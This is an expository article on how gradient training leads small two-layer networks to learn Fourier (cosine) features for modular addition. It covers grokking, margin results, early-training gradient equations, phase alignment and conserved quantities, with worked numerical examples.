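# How gradient training produces Fourier features in modular addition, and what has been proved about it

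## Modular addition, the two-layer network and Fourier modes

Modular addition adds two whole numbers, divides the sum by a fixed number p, called the modulus, and keeps the remainder. If p = 23, then 17 + 9 gives 3, the remainder when 26 is divided by 23. The possible results, called residues, are the whole numbers from 0 to p − 1. They wrap around like the hours on a clock, so adding 1 to p − 1 gives 0. With this addition, the residues form the cyclic group of order p.

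A small neural network can learn modular addition from examples, and since 2022 researchers have used it heavily as a test case because they can work out the network's method from its weights. The method is trigonometric, and a hidden neuron's weights, plotted against the residues 0 to p − 1, lie on a cosine wave. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them over thousands of steps in whatever direction reduces the error. No waves are built into the set-up, so it is not obvious why this process produces cosines. Researchers have tried to derive the waves mathematically from the weight updates, mostly in work from 2024 to 2026, and have succeeded for some parts of a training run and under some conditions.

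### The task and the network

The data come from a table with p rows and p columns, whose entry at row x and column y is (x + y) mod p. For p = 23, the table has 529 entries. Some experiments train on the full table of p² pairs, while others train on part of it and test on the rest.

Each residue enters the network as a one-hot vector, a list of p numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in the position of that residue. These vectors contain no information about the order of the residues, so at the start of training 4 is no closer to 5 than to 19. Any circular arrangement that appears in the weights must therefore come from the table of sums.

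The network has two layers of weights with M hidden neurons between them. Neuron m has one input weight for each residue, which together form the vector $\theta_m$, and one output weight for each possible answer, the vector $\xi_m$. Since the inputs are one-hot, the neuron simply looks up its weights for x and for y, adds them, and passes the sum through a fixed function σ, the activation. The result multiplies the neuron's output vector, and the network adds up these contributions:

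$$f(x,y)[j] = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \xi_m[j]\;\sigma\big(\theta_m[x]+\theta_m[y]\big)$$

This gives a score for every candidate answer j, and the network outputs the j with the highest score. In this version, both summands share one input vector, so 17 + 9 and 9 + 17 get identical scores. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) study it in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. Many other papers give each summand its own vector, so that a neuron computes $\sigma(u_m[x]+v_m[y])$ and has the output vector $w_m$. The two versions behave similarly, but a theorem about one does not automatically apply to the other.

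In practice σ is usually the ReLU, σ(s) = max(s, 0). Theorists prefer the quadratic activation, σ(s) = s², because the square of a sum of cosines is again a sum of cosines. The network needs some nonlinearity because with σ(s) = s, every score would be a function of x plus a function of y, and no set of such scores can pick out x + y for every pair.

Training also needs a loss, which measures the network's error. The cross-entropy loss uses the softmax function to turn the p scores into probabilities, by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The loss is minus the logarithm of the correct answer's probability, averaged or summed over the training pairs. A network whose weights are all close to zero gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, so its average cross-entropy is about log p, which is 3.14 for p = 23. The squared loss uses the scores directly,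 adding up the squared differences between them and the one-hot vector of the correct answer.

### Gradient flow, weight decay and grokking

Write Θ for all the weights together and L for the loss. Gradient descent starts from random weights of some typical size κ, the initialisation scale, and repeatedly takes a small step downhill, from Θ to $\Theta - \eta\nabla L(\Theta)$, where η is the learning rate. Proofs usually work with gradient flow instead. This is the limit in which the step size goes to zero and the weights follow a smooth path:

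$$\frac{d\Theta}{dt} = -\nabla L(\Theta) - \lambda\Theta$$

The last term is weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size. Setting λ = 0 removes it. Many experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately and has weight decay built in. Strictly speaking, a theorem about gradient flow does not apply to training with AdamW.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind large language models) on half of the division table modulo 97 and held out the other half. Its accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out half improved very little before step 100,000 and approached perfection only near step one million. They used the word "grokking" for this rise in held-out accuracy long after the network has fitted the training data.

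Weight decay has a large effect on grokking. Power and colleagues compared changes to the training procedure on a different table, the composition of permutations of five objects, and found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples the network needed compared with most of the alternatives. Whether grokking requires weight decay, or any regularisation, seems to depend on the set-up. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained transformers to add modulo 113 on 30% of the table and saw no grokking without regularisation. But the million-step run on division grokked without weight decay, and Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, got grokking on addition from plain gradient descent with a two-layer network and the squared loss. Many of the proofs assume training on the full table, where the question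 does not arise because there are no unseen examples to generalise to.

### Fourier modes on p points

Any list of p numbers is a sum of waves. For odd p, a weight vector v can be written in exactly one way as

$$v[j] = a_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2} a_k\cos\!\Big(\frac{2\pi k j}{p}+\varphi_k\Big)$$

The wave with index k is the Fourier mode of frequency k, and it completes k periods over the p residues. Its magnitude $a_k$ is its size, its phase $\varphi_k$ is its horizontal shift, and $a_0$ is the average of the list. The discrete Fourier transform computes $c_k = \sum_j v[j]\,e^{-2\pi i k j/p}$. For k ≥ 1, the magnitude is $2|c_k|/p$ and the phase is the angle of the complex number $c_k$. Frequencies above p/2 are redundant because a wave with p − k periods matches one with k periods at every whole number, so the two count as one frequency.

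With p = 5 there are only two frequencies apart from the constant:

| Residue j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1, phase 0 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Frequency 2, phase 0 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Example vector v | 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The example vector v is 1.45 times the top row plus 0.55 times the middle row. Frequency 1 accounts for about 87% of its squared magnitude. If the coefficient 0.55 were zero, v would be a pure wave.

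Moving every entry of v one place to the right gives (0, 2, 0, −1, −1). The magnitudes are still 1.45 and 0.55, but the phases change from 0 to −72 degrees at frequency 1 and from 0 to −144 degrees at frequency 2. Adding 1 to every residue therefore only shifts the phase of each mode by a fixed angle, which is why these waves suit modular addition so well. A spike such as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) is at the opposite extreme from a pure wave because it contains equal amounts of both frequencies. It equals 0.2 plus 0.4 times each of the two cosines.

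### Why waves can add

Take a neuron with quadratic activation, input weights cos(ωx + φ) and output weights cos(ωj + ψ), where ω = 2πk/p. Squaring the sum of its two inputs produces, among other things, twice the product of two cosines. Two applications of a school identity do the rest:

$$2\cos(\omega x+\varphi)\cos(\omega y+\varphi) = \cos(\omega(x+y)+2\varphi)+\cos(\omega(x-y))$$

$$\cos(\omega(x+y)+2\varphi)\cos(\omega j+\psi) = \tfrac12\cos(\omega(x+y-j)+2\varphi-\psi)+\tfrac12\cos(\omega(x+y+j)+2\varphi+\psi)$$

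The sum x + y appears on the right of the first line, although it was not an input to the neuron. In the second line, the term with x + y − j is the useful one. If 2φ = ψ, it peaks at the correct answer for every x and y. Taking the remainder requires no extra step, because a wave that completes a whole number of periods over p residues has the same value at 26 as at 3 when p = 23.

The output phase ψ should be twice the input phase φ, because each summand passes through the same input wave and contributes one φ. The phase misalignment D = 2φ − ψ measures how far a neuron is from this condition, and phase alignment is the convergence of D to zero during training. For a frequency-1 neuron with p = 23, a misalignment of about 16 degrees moves the peak onto the neighbouring residue, and at 180 degrees the useful term gives the correct answer its lowest score. With separate input vectors, the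 same algebra holds, and D becomes the sum of the two input phases minus the output phase.

A single neuron cannot remove the other terms of the expansion, but most of them vary with φ, so they cancel over a group of neurons at the same frequency with phases spread evenly round the circle, while the useful terms add up. He and colleagues worked out the total for an idealised network in which every frequency has equally many neurons, all neurons have equal strength, and the phases balance. For two different summands x and y, and up to a common factor, the correct answer scores p/2 − 1, the residues 2x and 2y score p/4 − 1 each, and everything else scores −1. For 17 + 9 modulo 23 this means 10.5 for the correct answer 3, 4.75 for the false peaks at 11 and 18, and −1 for the other twenty residues. The false peaks remain because the terms that produce them do not depend on φ. They do no harm,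 because softmax gives the correct answer a larger share of the probability as the weights grow.

### What trained networks look like

Nanda and colleagues were the first to closely analyze a trained network. Their one-layer transformer, with p = 113, relied almost entirely on five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). It represented each input as an angle at these frequencies and combined the angles with the same kind of trigonometric identity. Performance fell to chance when they deleted the five frequencies and improved slightly when they deleted the other 95%.

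In the same month, Gromov wrote down explicit cosine weights for a two-layer quadratic network with separate input vectors. The phases are random except that the two input phases must add up to the output phase. These weights solve the task, and accuracy improves as the network gets wider. Gromov also found that trained networks had periodic weights whose phases nearly obeyed the same rule, more closely after AdamW than after plain gradient descent. The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that in earlier work networks with a single hidden layer used about p/2 frequencies, which is nearly all of them, while one-layer transformers used far fewer.

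The clearest example comes from He and colleagues, who trained networks with 512 ReLU neurons and a shared input vector on the full addition table for p = 23, using cross-entropy and AdamW with a learning rate of 0.0001. The runs used no weight decay, according to the web account of the same work by He, Wang and colleagues (2025). After training, each neuron's input and output weights lay at the same single frequency, apart from small remainders, and fitted cosines matched the weights almost exactly. When He and colleagues plotted ψ against 2φ for all 512 neurons, the points fell on the diagonal. The neurons covered all 11 frequencies with similar magnitudes, and the phases within each frequency group were close to evenly spread. Each group had about 46 neurons, and a much narrower network could not spread its phases so smoothly. He and colleagues report that the pattern holds across choices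 of p, provided the network is wide enough and trains properly.

He and colleagues trained a network with ReLU and then replaced the activation without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with s², s⁴, the absolute value |s| or the exponential function, but dropped with s or s³ to about 4%, which is what guessing among 23 answers would give. This happens because ReLU(s) is half of s plus half of |s|, and the contribution of the s half cancels when the phases are evenly spread, leaving the |s| half, which is an even function like s². This is a decent argument for analysing the quadratic activation in place of ReLU, though it concerns finished weights and not training. He and colleagues also found that quadratic networks often train unstably, with a few neurons outgrowing the rest.

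### Endpoints and trajectories

Two kinds of result can be proved about such a pattern. An endpoint result shows that certain weights solve the task, or that they are the best by some criterion. A trajectory result shows that gradient updates lead from a given start to those weights. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls these the reverse and forward questions, respectively, and points out that the fact that Fourier features can represent modular addition does not imply that training must find them. Gromov's cosine weights and the calculation with the scores 10.5, 4.75 and −1 both answer the reverse question.

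The main result about the endpoint of training concerns the margin. With the overall size of the weights fixed, the margin is the smallest difference, over all pairs in the table, between the correct answer's score and the highest score of any other answer. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied a quadratic network with separate input vectors and at least 4(p − 1) neurons. They proved that whenever the weights have the largest possible margin on the full table, for one particular measure of weight size, every neuron has a single frequency and D = 0, and every frequency occurs in the network.

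This result is linked to training only indirectly, through an older theorem that the global minimisers of a regularised loss approach the largest margin as the regularisation goes to zero. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent reaches a global minimiser, which frequency a given neuron ends up with, or how long that takes. Training could in principle end somewhere else, since Morwani and colleagues construct weights for the same quadratic network that fit every entry of the table and are not sparse in frequency at all. In their experiments, gradient descent with a small penalty on the weights did approach the maximum margin, but this does not prove that it will do so in general.

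Any theorem that training drives each neuron to a single frequency needs conditions. Memana (2026) proved in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a lone ReLU neuron trained on the full table has a positive probability of becoming inactive on every input, after which its weights stop changing while still spread over several frequencies. This does not conflict with the behavior of the 512-neuron network, because one neuron cannot learn the table.

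Results about the training trajectory are also more recent. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (June 2025), Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues wrote that a precise theoretical explanation of how Fourier features emerge was still an open problem. Trajectory results depend on the activation, the loss, the starting weights, the training data and the optimiser, and they often cover only part of the training run. The easiest part to analyse is the early phase, while the weights are still so small that the network gives every answer nearly the same probability.

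## What the first gradient steps do to the weights' Fourier modes

For one training pair, the derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of answer j is the probability of j, minus 1 if j is correct. Early in training, every answer has a probability of about 1/p, so for every pair the negative gradient is about 1 − 1/p for the correct answer's score and −1/p for each of the others.

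A neuron's gradient depends on the other neurons only through these probabilities, so if the probabilities are constant, each neuron changes independently of the others. He et al. bound the error of treating the probabilities as constant in a network of M quadratic neurons. If no weight exceeds B in absolute value, every probability lies within (exp(8MB³) − 1)/p of 1/p. In one of their runs, 512 neurons started with weights of at most 0.02, which makes the exponent 0.033 and puts the probabilities within about 3% of 1/p. If the weights grow to 0.1, the exponent is 4.1 and the bound is useless. The bound assumes the worst case, in which all neurons add to the same score, so the approximation probably lasts somewhat longer than it guarantees.

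### Convolution and the doubled phase

Take one quadratic neuron with input vector θ and output vector ξ, and sum the loss over the full table. With uniform probabilities, the downhill direction for the output weight at j is

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi[j]}\approx\sum_{x+y\equiv j}(\theta[x]+\theta[y])^2-\frac1p\sum_{x,y}(\theta[x]+\theta[y])^2$$

The left-hand sum runs over the p pairs whose answer is j, and the other term subtracts the average over all answers. Now expand the squares. Among the pairs with answer j, x takes every value once and so does y, so the terms θ[x]² and θ[y]² add the same amount for every j and cancel against the average. Only the cross terms remain:

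$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \xi[j]}\approx 2\,(\theta*\theta)[j]-\text{constant},\qquad (\theta*\theta)[j]=\sum_{x}\theta[x]\,\theta[j-x]$$

The sum θ∗θ is the circular convolution of the input vector with itself, "circular" because the index j − x wraps around modulo p. It appears because the table is an addition table, in which the output weight at j collects products of input weights whose positions add up to j. The input weights get a similar sum, which pairs each θ[x] with the output weight at x + j:

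$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta[j]}\approx 4\sum_x \theta[x]\,\xi[x+j]-\text{constant}$$

The Fourier transform turns convolutions into products. Write $\hat\theta_k$ and $\hat\xi_k$ for the complex Fourier coefficients of the two vectors, and a bar for the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the angle. For every k other than 0,

$$\frac{d\hat\xi_k}{dt}\approx 2\,\hat\theta_k^{\,2},\qquad \frac{d\hat\theta_k}{dt}\approx 4\,\hat\xi_k\,\overline{\hat\theta_k}$$

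Each Fourier component therefore affects only the updates to components of the same frequency k. The constants affect only k = 0, where they cancel the other terms, so the averages of the two vectors don't change.

Squaring a complex number squares its magnitude and doubles its angle. Per unit of time, an input wave of magnitude α and phase φ therefore adds a wave of magnitude pα² and phase 2φ to the output weights. If the output wave has magnitude β and phase ψ, the input weights receive a wave of magnitude 2pαβ and phase ψ − φ. The alignment condition ψ = 2φ thus appears in the gradient from the start of training.

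Both updates point uphill on a single function of the neuron's own weights, its energy function:

$$E=\frac{p^2}{2}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}\alpha_k^2\,\beta_k\cos D_k$$

Here $D_k$ is the phase misalignment at frequency k. Each frequency has its own term. The sum of E over the neurons is the total amount by which the correct scores exceed the average score across the table. He and colleagues point out that early training therefore increases an average margin, which connects early training to the margin results of Morwani and colleagues.

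### One step by hand for p = 5

Let the input weights be a frequency-1 cosine that peaks at residue 1, so its phase is −72 degrees. We use a magnitude of 1 to keep the numbers readable.

| Residue j | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input weights θ | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 |
| Convolution θ∗θ | −2.02 | 0.77 | 2.5 | 0.77 | −2.02 |

The five pairs with answer 2 are (0, 2), (2, 0), (1, 1), (3, 4) and (4, 3). Their products are 0.10, 0.10, 1, 0.65 and 0.65, which sum to 2.5. The input weights sum to zero, so there is no constant to subtract, and a gradient step with learning rate η adds 2η times the bottom row to the output weights. That row is a cosine of magnitude 2.5 that peaks at residue 2, with phase −144 degrees. The input wave peaks at 1, and the output update peaks at 2 because 1 + 1 = 2. An input wave that peaks at 3 would give an output update that peaks at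 1, because 3 + 3 = 6 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 5. With realistic weights of 0.01 instead of 1, the bottom row shrinks by a factor of 10,000 and keeps its shape.

The change in the input weights depends on the output wave's current phase. If that phase is −144 degrees, the step adds a wave of phase −144 + 72 = −72 degrees to the input weights. This is their own phase, so they grow without shifting. If the output phase is 0, the step adds a wave of phase +72 degrees, which moves the input weights' peak from residue 1 through 0 towards residue 4, while the output phase moves towards −144 degrees. Both shifts reduce the misalignment, but following them to completion takes more than one step.

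The frequencies stay separate when the weight vector contains more than one. Convolving the earlier example vector (2, 0, −1, −1, 0), whose magnitudes are 1.45 and 0.55, with itself gives (6, 1, −4, −4, 1), which is 5.24 times the frequency-1 cosine plus 0.76 times the frequency-2 cosine. The convolution squares each magnitude and multiplies it by 2.5, so a larger mode gets a more than proportionally larger update. Frequency 1 accounts for 87% of the squared magnitude of the weights and 98% of that of the update.

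### Deriving the waves from the data

The calculation above used the Fourier transform because it was known to work. Wang and colleagues wanted to derive the waves from the training data instead. Each neuron in their network has two input vectors, u and v, and an output vector, w. The activation σ can be any smooth function with σ(0) = 0, and c₁ and c₂ are its first and second derivatives at zero. For GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that they used in most of their experiments, c₁ is 0.5 and c₂ is about 0.8.

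Their Proposition 1 expands the gradient for an arbitrary distribution of training triples, each made up of two summands x and y and a label z. Suppose no weight exceeds ε in absolute value. Without weight decay, and with the learning rate set to 1, the result for a single neuron is

$$\frac{du[x]}{dt}=r_x\Big\{c_1\,\mathbb E\big[w[z]-\bar w\,\big|\,x\big]+c_2\,\mathbb E\big[(u[x]+v[y])(w[z]-\bar w)\,\big|\,x\big]\Big\}+O(\epsilon^3)$$

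Here $r_x$ is the share of training examples whose left summand is x, $\mathbb E[\,\cdot\,|\,x]$ is the average over those examples, and $\bar w$ is the mean of the output weights. The constant hidden in the remainder grows with the number of neurons because each score is a sum over all neurons.

Apart from the weights and the activation, the formula depends only on how often each label, or each combination of second summand and label, occurs with a given x. *Probability Signature* (Yao and Xu, 2025) introduced such conditional statistics, called probability signatures, to explain how language models arrange their word vectors.

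On the full addition table, the c₁ term is zero. If x is fixed and y runs through the residues, the answer takes every value exactly once, so the average of w[z] is just $\bar w$. One summand alone carries no information about the sum. The part of the c₂ term that contains u[x] vanishes for the same reason, and Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues gives what is left. For the full table it reads

$$\frac{du[x]}{dt}=-\lambda u[x]+\frac{c_2}{p}\Big[\frac1p\sum_y v[y]\,w[x+y]-\bar v\,\bar w\Big]+O(\epsilon^3)$$

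with matching equations for v and w. Weight decay shrinks every frequency at the same relative rate.

An activation with c₂ = 0, such as tanh, loses the whole signal at this order. Wang and colleagues trained networks on 80% of the table, with some labels made random. Tanh networks generalised very poorly, and linear ones could hardly fit even the training data. Quadratic and ReLU networks did well with a suitable weight decay, although the theorem does not cover ReLU, which has a kink at zero.

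In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) also give evidence about the missing c₁ term. They trained a network, with one shared vector per number, on ordinary addition and on a modular sum. In ordinary addition, a larger summand makes larger answers more likely, and the vectors soon formed an ordered line. In the modular task, the vectors of all the numbers at first pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network made no progress. Later the vectors formed a ring on which neighbouring numbers differed by 19 (1, 20, 39 and so on). A single wave produces this ring if its frequency times 19 leaves a remainder of 1 or −1 when divided by the modulus. For small random starts, Yao and colleagues also prove that statistics involving more of the other inputs enter the gradient with extra factors of the weight scale, which is consistent with the order in which the vectors changed.

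The waves come from the sum over y in Theorem 1. For each x, let $S_x$ be the p × p matrix with a 1 in row y and column x + y, for every y, and 0 elsewhere. The sum is $v^\top S_x w$, and $S_x/p$ is the table of joint probabilities of y and z given x. Multiplying a vector by $S_1$ shifts its entries cyclically by one place, so for p = 5 it turns (a, b, c, d, e) into (b, c, d, e, a).

A shift by x followed by a shift by y is a shift by x + y, in either order, so these matrices commute. Commuting matrices of this kind share a set of eigenvectors, vectors that each matrix only multiplies by a number. To find them, suppose $S_1q=\mu q$. Then q[y + 1] = μq[y] for every y. Going p steps round the circle multiplies an entry by $\mu^p$ and leads back to the same entry, so $\mu^p=1$. The solutions are $\mu=e^{2\pi i k/p}$, and the entries of q are $e^{2\pi i k y/p}$ up to a common factor. Their real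 and imaginary parts are the cosine and sine of frequency k.

Rewriting the three weight vectors in terms of these eigenvectors splits the system into separate equations for each nonzero frequency:

$$\frac{d\hat u_k}{dt}\approx C\,\hat w_k\overline{\hat v_k}-\lambda\hat u_k,\qquad \frac{d\hat v_k}{dt}\approx C\,\hat w_k\overline{\hat u_k}-\lambda\hat v_k,\qquad \frac{d\hat w_k}{dt}\approx C\,\hat u_k\hat v_k-\lambda\hat w_k$$

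The constant C is positive when c₂ is positive. The angle of $\hat u_k\hat v_k$ is the sum of the two input phases, which corresponds to the doubled phase in a network with separate input vectors.

### Whether the earlier analysis assumed the waves

Wang and colleagues write that the analysis by He and colleagues has to presuppose a link between the Fourier basis and modular addition. This is a fair account of how He and colleagues came to use the basis. They chose the Fourier transform because they had seen cosines in trained networks.

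Every list of p numbers is a sum of waves, so the derivation assumes nothing about the weights by writing them in that form. He and colleagues compute the gradient entry by entry in ordinary coordinates, then substitute the expansion of arbitrary weights. The terms that would mix two frequencies sum to zero over the addition table, which would not happen in an unsuitable basis. Some of their later theorems do assume that every neuron starts at a single frequency, but this condition on the starting weights does not affect the gradient formula.

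The derivation by Wang and colleagues is most useful as a way to predict what networks learn on other tasks. Before training, one computes the matrices of conditional probabilities from the data and looks for their common eigenvectors. They tested this on XOR with the numbers 0 to 63. XOR compares the binary digits of two numbers and puts a 1 wherever they differ. Its matrices also commute, and their common eigenvectors are the Walsh–Hadamard vectors. Each of these vectors corresponds to a subset of the six binary digits, and its entry for a number is +1 if an even number of those digits are 1 and −1 if an odd number are. As predicted, a trained network developed neurons whose three weight vectors were concentrated on the same Walsh–Hadamard vector, and these neurons grew.

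A few months earlier, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already covered XOR in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, which treats all finite groups. These include operations in which the order matters, such as carrying out one permutation after another. The matrices of such an operation do not all commute, so they have no complete set of common eigenvectors, and the recipe fails without modification. Irreducible representations, some of which are matrix-valued, then take the place of the waves.

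### Missing pairs and wrong labels

The results so far assume the full table with correct labels. In most of their experiments, Wang and colleagues trained on 80% of the pairs and gave random labels to a fraction of them. Let ρ be the fraction of the table used for training and α the fraction of training labels that are random. Their Theorem 2 gives the average of the leading gradient over all choices of the pairs and the random labels, which is 1 − α times the full-table gradient. This average does not depend on ρ, and random labels shrink it without changing its direction because they favour no frequency.

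A network trains on one particular selection, however, whose gradient deviates from the average. With the learning rate at 1, Theorem 2 bounds the variance of this deviation, up to a constant factor, by

$$\frac{(1-\rho)+\alpha}{\rho\,p^3}\,\big(c_1^2\epsilon^2+c_2^2\epsilon^4\big)$$

When pairs are missing, the c₁ term no longer vanishes, because the labels that occur with a given x are not perfectly balanced. The resulting deviation is proportional to ε, whereas the signal is proportional to ε². A quadratic activation avoids the problem because its c₁ is zero, but GELU does not.

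In a GELU run like theirs, with p = 113, 2,000 neurons, starting weights of about 0.02 and 10% random labels, the deviation in a typical input weight's gradient at the first step is an estimated twenty times as large as the signal. The deviation does not average out over time, because the same pairs are missing at every step. The equations for the modes therefore describe the opening steps of such a run poorly.

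As a neuron's weights grow, the signal grows relative to the deviation, because the signal increases with the square of the weights and the deviation only in proportion to them. If the weights also come to lie on one wave, the p products in the sum over y reinforce each other. This makes the signal about √p times larger than it is for random weights of the same size, which is more than ten times larger for p = 113.

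Measurements fit this picture reasonably well. Wang and colleagues compared the true gradient with two predictions, one from the statistics of the actual training set and one from the shift matrices of the full table. Both predictions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with the true gradient, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The comparison pools all the weights, so neurons with large gradients dominate it. These are probably neurons that have already grown, so the result supports the equations for them more than for the first steps of training.

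A smaller test on the full table avoids the sampling problem. With p = 7 and 50 GELU neurons, Wang and colleagues ran exact training and the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and for 93% of these the simplified equations ended at the same frequency as exact training. Random guessing would match a third of the time, since p = 7 has only three frequencies. The agreement is clearly better than chance, but the sample is only about 25 neurons.

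The same statistics explain why, early in training, the loss falls faster on randomly labelled pairs than on correctly labelled ones, although the random labels follow no rule. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pairs that happen to share both a summand and a label. The shared summand gives them similar hidden activations, so a weight change that helps one tends to help the other. Two correctly labelled pairs never match in this way, because each answer occurs once per row and once per column of the addition table. With p = 113 and 10% random labels, a randomly labelled pair matches 1.98 other pairs on average, and a correctly labelled pair matches 0.2.

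To check the explanation, they took the wrong labels from a different table. Each answer also appears once per row and column in this table, but renaming the numbers cannot turn it into addition. For this table, counting partners predicts that the wrong labels lead only while they make up less than half of the data, and the experimental results matched this prediction.

### From a direction to an endpoint

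A gradient formula gives the direction in which the weights move. With p = 23, starting weights of 0.02 and a learning rate of 0.0001, which He and colleagues used for a quadratic network, a single step changes an output weight by at most about 0.005% of its starting size. Randomly initialised weights therefore still look random after the step. They contain all (p − 1)/2 frequencies, and the step updates all of them. The formula alone does not show which frequency will dominate a neuron, or whether the phases will align before the scores become too large for the approximation to hold.

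The equations for the modes also cannot hold for an entire run. Without weight decay, their solutions typically reach infinity in finite time, because each growth rate is a product of two growing quantities. Wang and colleagues claim only that the equations capture the dominant terms of the gradient when the weights are small.

In their work on groups, He and colleagues prove what neurons converge to under a modified version of training. They keep every weight vector at length 1 and multiply the scores by a small fixed factor, so that the predictions stay nearly uniform. They train quadratic neurons with separate input vectors on the full table, using gradient flow from random starts. Under the simplified loss, which treats the predicted probabilities as exactly uniform, they prove that every neuron converges with probability one to a single irreducible representation. For modular addition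 with odd p, this means each neuron converges to a single frequency with D = 0.

They also bound the distance between this simplified flow and the flow of the true loss. For any fixed length of time, a small enough factor keeps the two as close as desired. But the bound grows exponentially with time, and convergence concerns unlimited time, so the bound does not extend the convergence result to the true loss.

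## How one frequency grows and its phases align

He and colleagues follow the gradient formula over time to see how a neuron's phases align and how quickly its waves grow. They consider a neuron with quadratic activation and a shared input vector, and use gradient flow without weight decay on the cross-entropy summed over all p² pairs. Early in training, it is enough to study one frequency in one neuron.

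### Two magnitudes and two phases

Four numbers describe the neuron at that frequency: the magnitude α and phase φ of its input wave, and the magnitude β and phase ψ of its output wave. Per unit of time, the gradient adds a wave of magnitude 2pαβ and phase ψ − φ to the input weights. The part of this addition that is in step with the existing input wave changes α, and the part that is a quarter period out of step changes φ. Splitting the addition to the output weights in the same way gives

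$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt}=2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D,\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

$$\frac{d\varphi}{dt}=-2p\,\beta\sin D,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=p\,\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\sin D$$

where D = 2φ − ψ is the phase misalignment. Taking twice the φ equation minus the ψ equation gives

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=-p\Big(4\beta+\frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\Big)\sin D$$

The main text of the preprint by He and colleagues has a misprinted minus sign inside the bracket, as does their web account. The preprint's appendix has the correct plus sign, which follows from the two phase equations.

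If D is between 0 and 180 degrees, φ falls and ψ rises, so 2φ and ψ move towards each other. If D is between 0 and −180 degrees, φ rises and ψ falls, so D again moves towards zero. The phases stop moving when D = 0.

In these equations, growth and alignment reinforce each other. Both growth rates are proportional to cos D, so when D is 60 degrees the waves grow half as fast as aligned waves of the same size, and growth speeds up as D falls towards zero. D falls at a rate proportional to the size of the waves, so larger waves align faster.

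### Two conserved quantities

Two combinations of these numbers stay constant, and they reduce the system to one variable. The first is α² − 2β². Its rate of change is 2α · 2pαβ cos D − 4β · pα² cos D, and the two terms cancel. So neither wave can grow large without the other, and once both are large, α is about 1.41 times β.

The second is α²β sin D. He and colleagues verify this by differentiating the product, but complex numbers make the reason easier to see. Take the Fourier coefficients from the gradient formula and form

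$$z=\hat\theta_k^{\,2}\;\overline{\hat\xi_k}$$

This number has angle D, and its distance from zero is proportional to α²β. Substituting the update rules for the two coefficients gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt}=8\,|\hat\theta_k|^2\,|\hat\xi_k|^2+2\,|\hat\theta_k|^4$$

The right-hand side is real and positive, so z moves right along a horizontal line in the complex plane. Its height, which is proportional to α²β sin D, stays constant, so its angle shrinks towards zero, which is phase alignment. The horizontal position of z is proportional to this frequency's term in the energy function, so the energy rises throughout.

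The argument also works for a neuron with separate input vectors. The product of the two input coefficients and the conjugate of the output coefficient again moves straight to the right, and its angle is still D. He and colleagues found this kind of alignment in experiments in their work on groups. When they plotted each neuron's output phase against the sum of its input phases, the points lay close to the diagonal.

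Now suppose, as He and colleagues do, that both magnitudes start at the same value κ. Let R = β/κ be the growth of the output wave over its starting value. The first conserved quantity gives α² = κ²(2R² − 1), and the second then becomes

$$\sin D(t)=\frac{\sin D(0)}{R\,(2R^2-1)}$$

The misalignment D thus depends only on its starting value and on how much the output wave has grown. Suppose D starts at 60 degrees, whose sine is 0.866. When the output wave has doubled, R(2R² − 1) is 2 × 7 = 14, so the sine of D is 0.866/14 = 0.062 and D is about 3.5 degrees. The table follows the same neuron further. The times, in units of 1/(pκ), come from integrating the equations numerically.

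| Growth of output wave, R | 1 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of input wave | 1 | 1.46 | 1.87 | 2.65 | 4.12 | 7 |
| Misalignment D | 60° | 19° | 9.5° | 3.5° | 1.0° | 0.2° |
| Time | 0 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.57 |

For large R the denominator is close to 2R³, so each further doubling of the output wave divides the misalignment by about eight.

The last columns of the table also show the growth speeding up. When D is near zero and the waves are well above their starting size, β grows at the rate 2pβ², so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Under the simplified equations, the neuron in the table would reach infinite size at time 0.67, and a neuron that starts perfectly aligned would do so at 0.62. The equations have no solution beyond the time when a neuron reaches infinite size, and D reaches zero only as the magnitudes become infinite,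 whereas He and colleagues write that D goes to zero as t goes to infinity. In real training, the predictions stop being uniform before the magnitudes become infinite, which slows the growth.

### Starting above 90 degrees

If D is above 90 degrees, cos D is negative, and both waves shrink while the gradient rotates their phases. They shrink because a neuron this misaligned lowers the scores of the correct answers on average. The preprint's explanatory text mistakenly gives the condition for shrinking as D below 90 degrees, but its equations and proofs have the inequality right.

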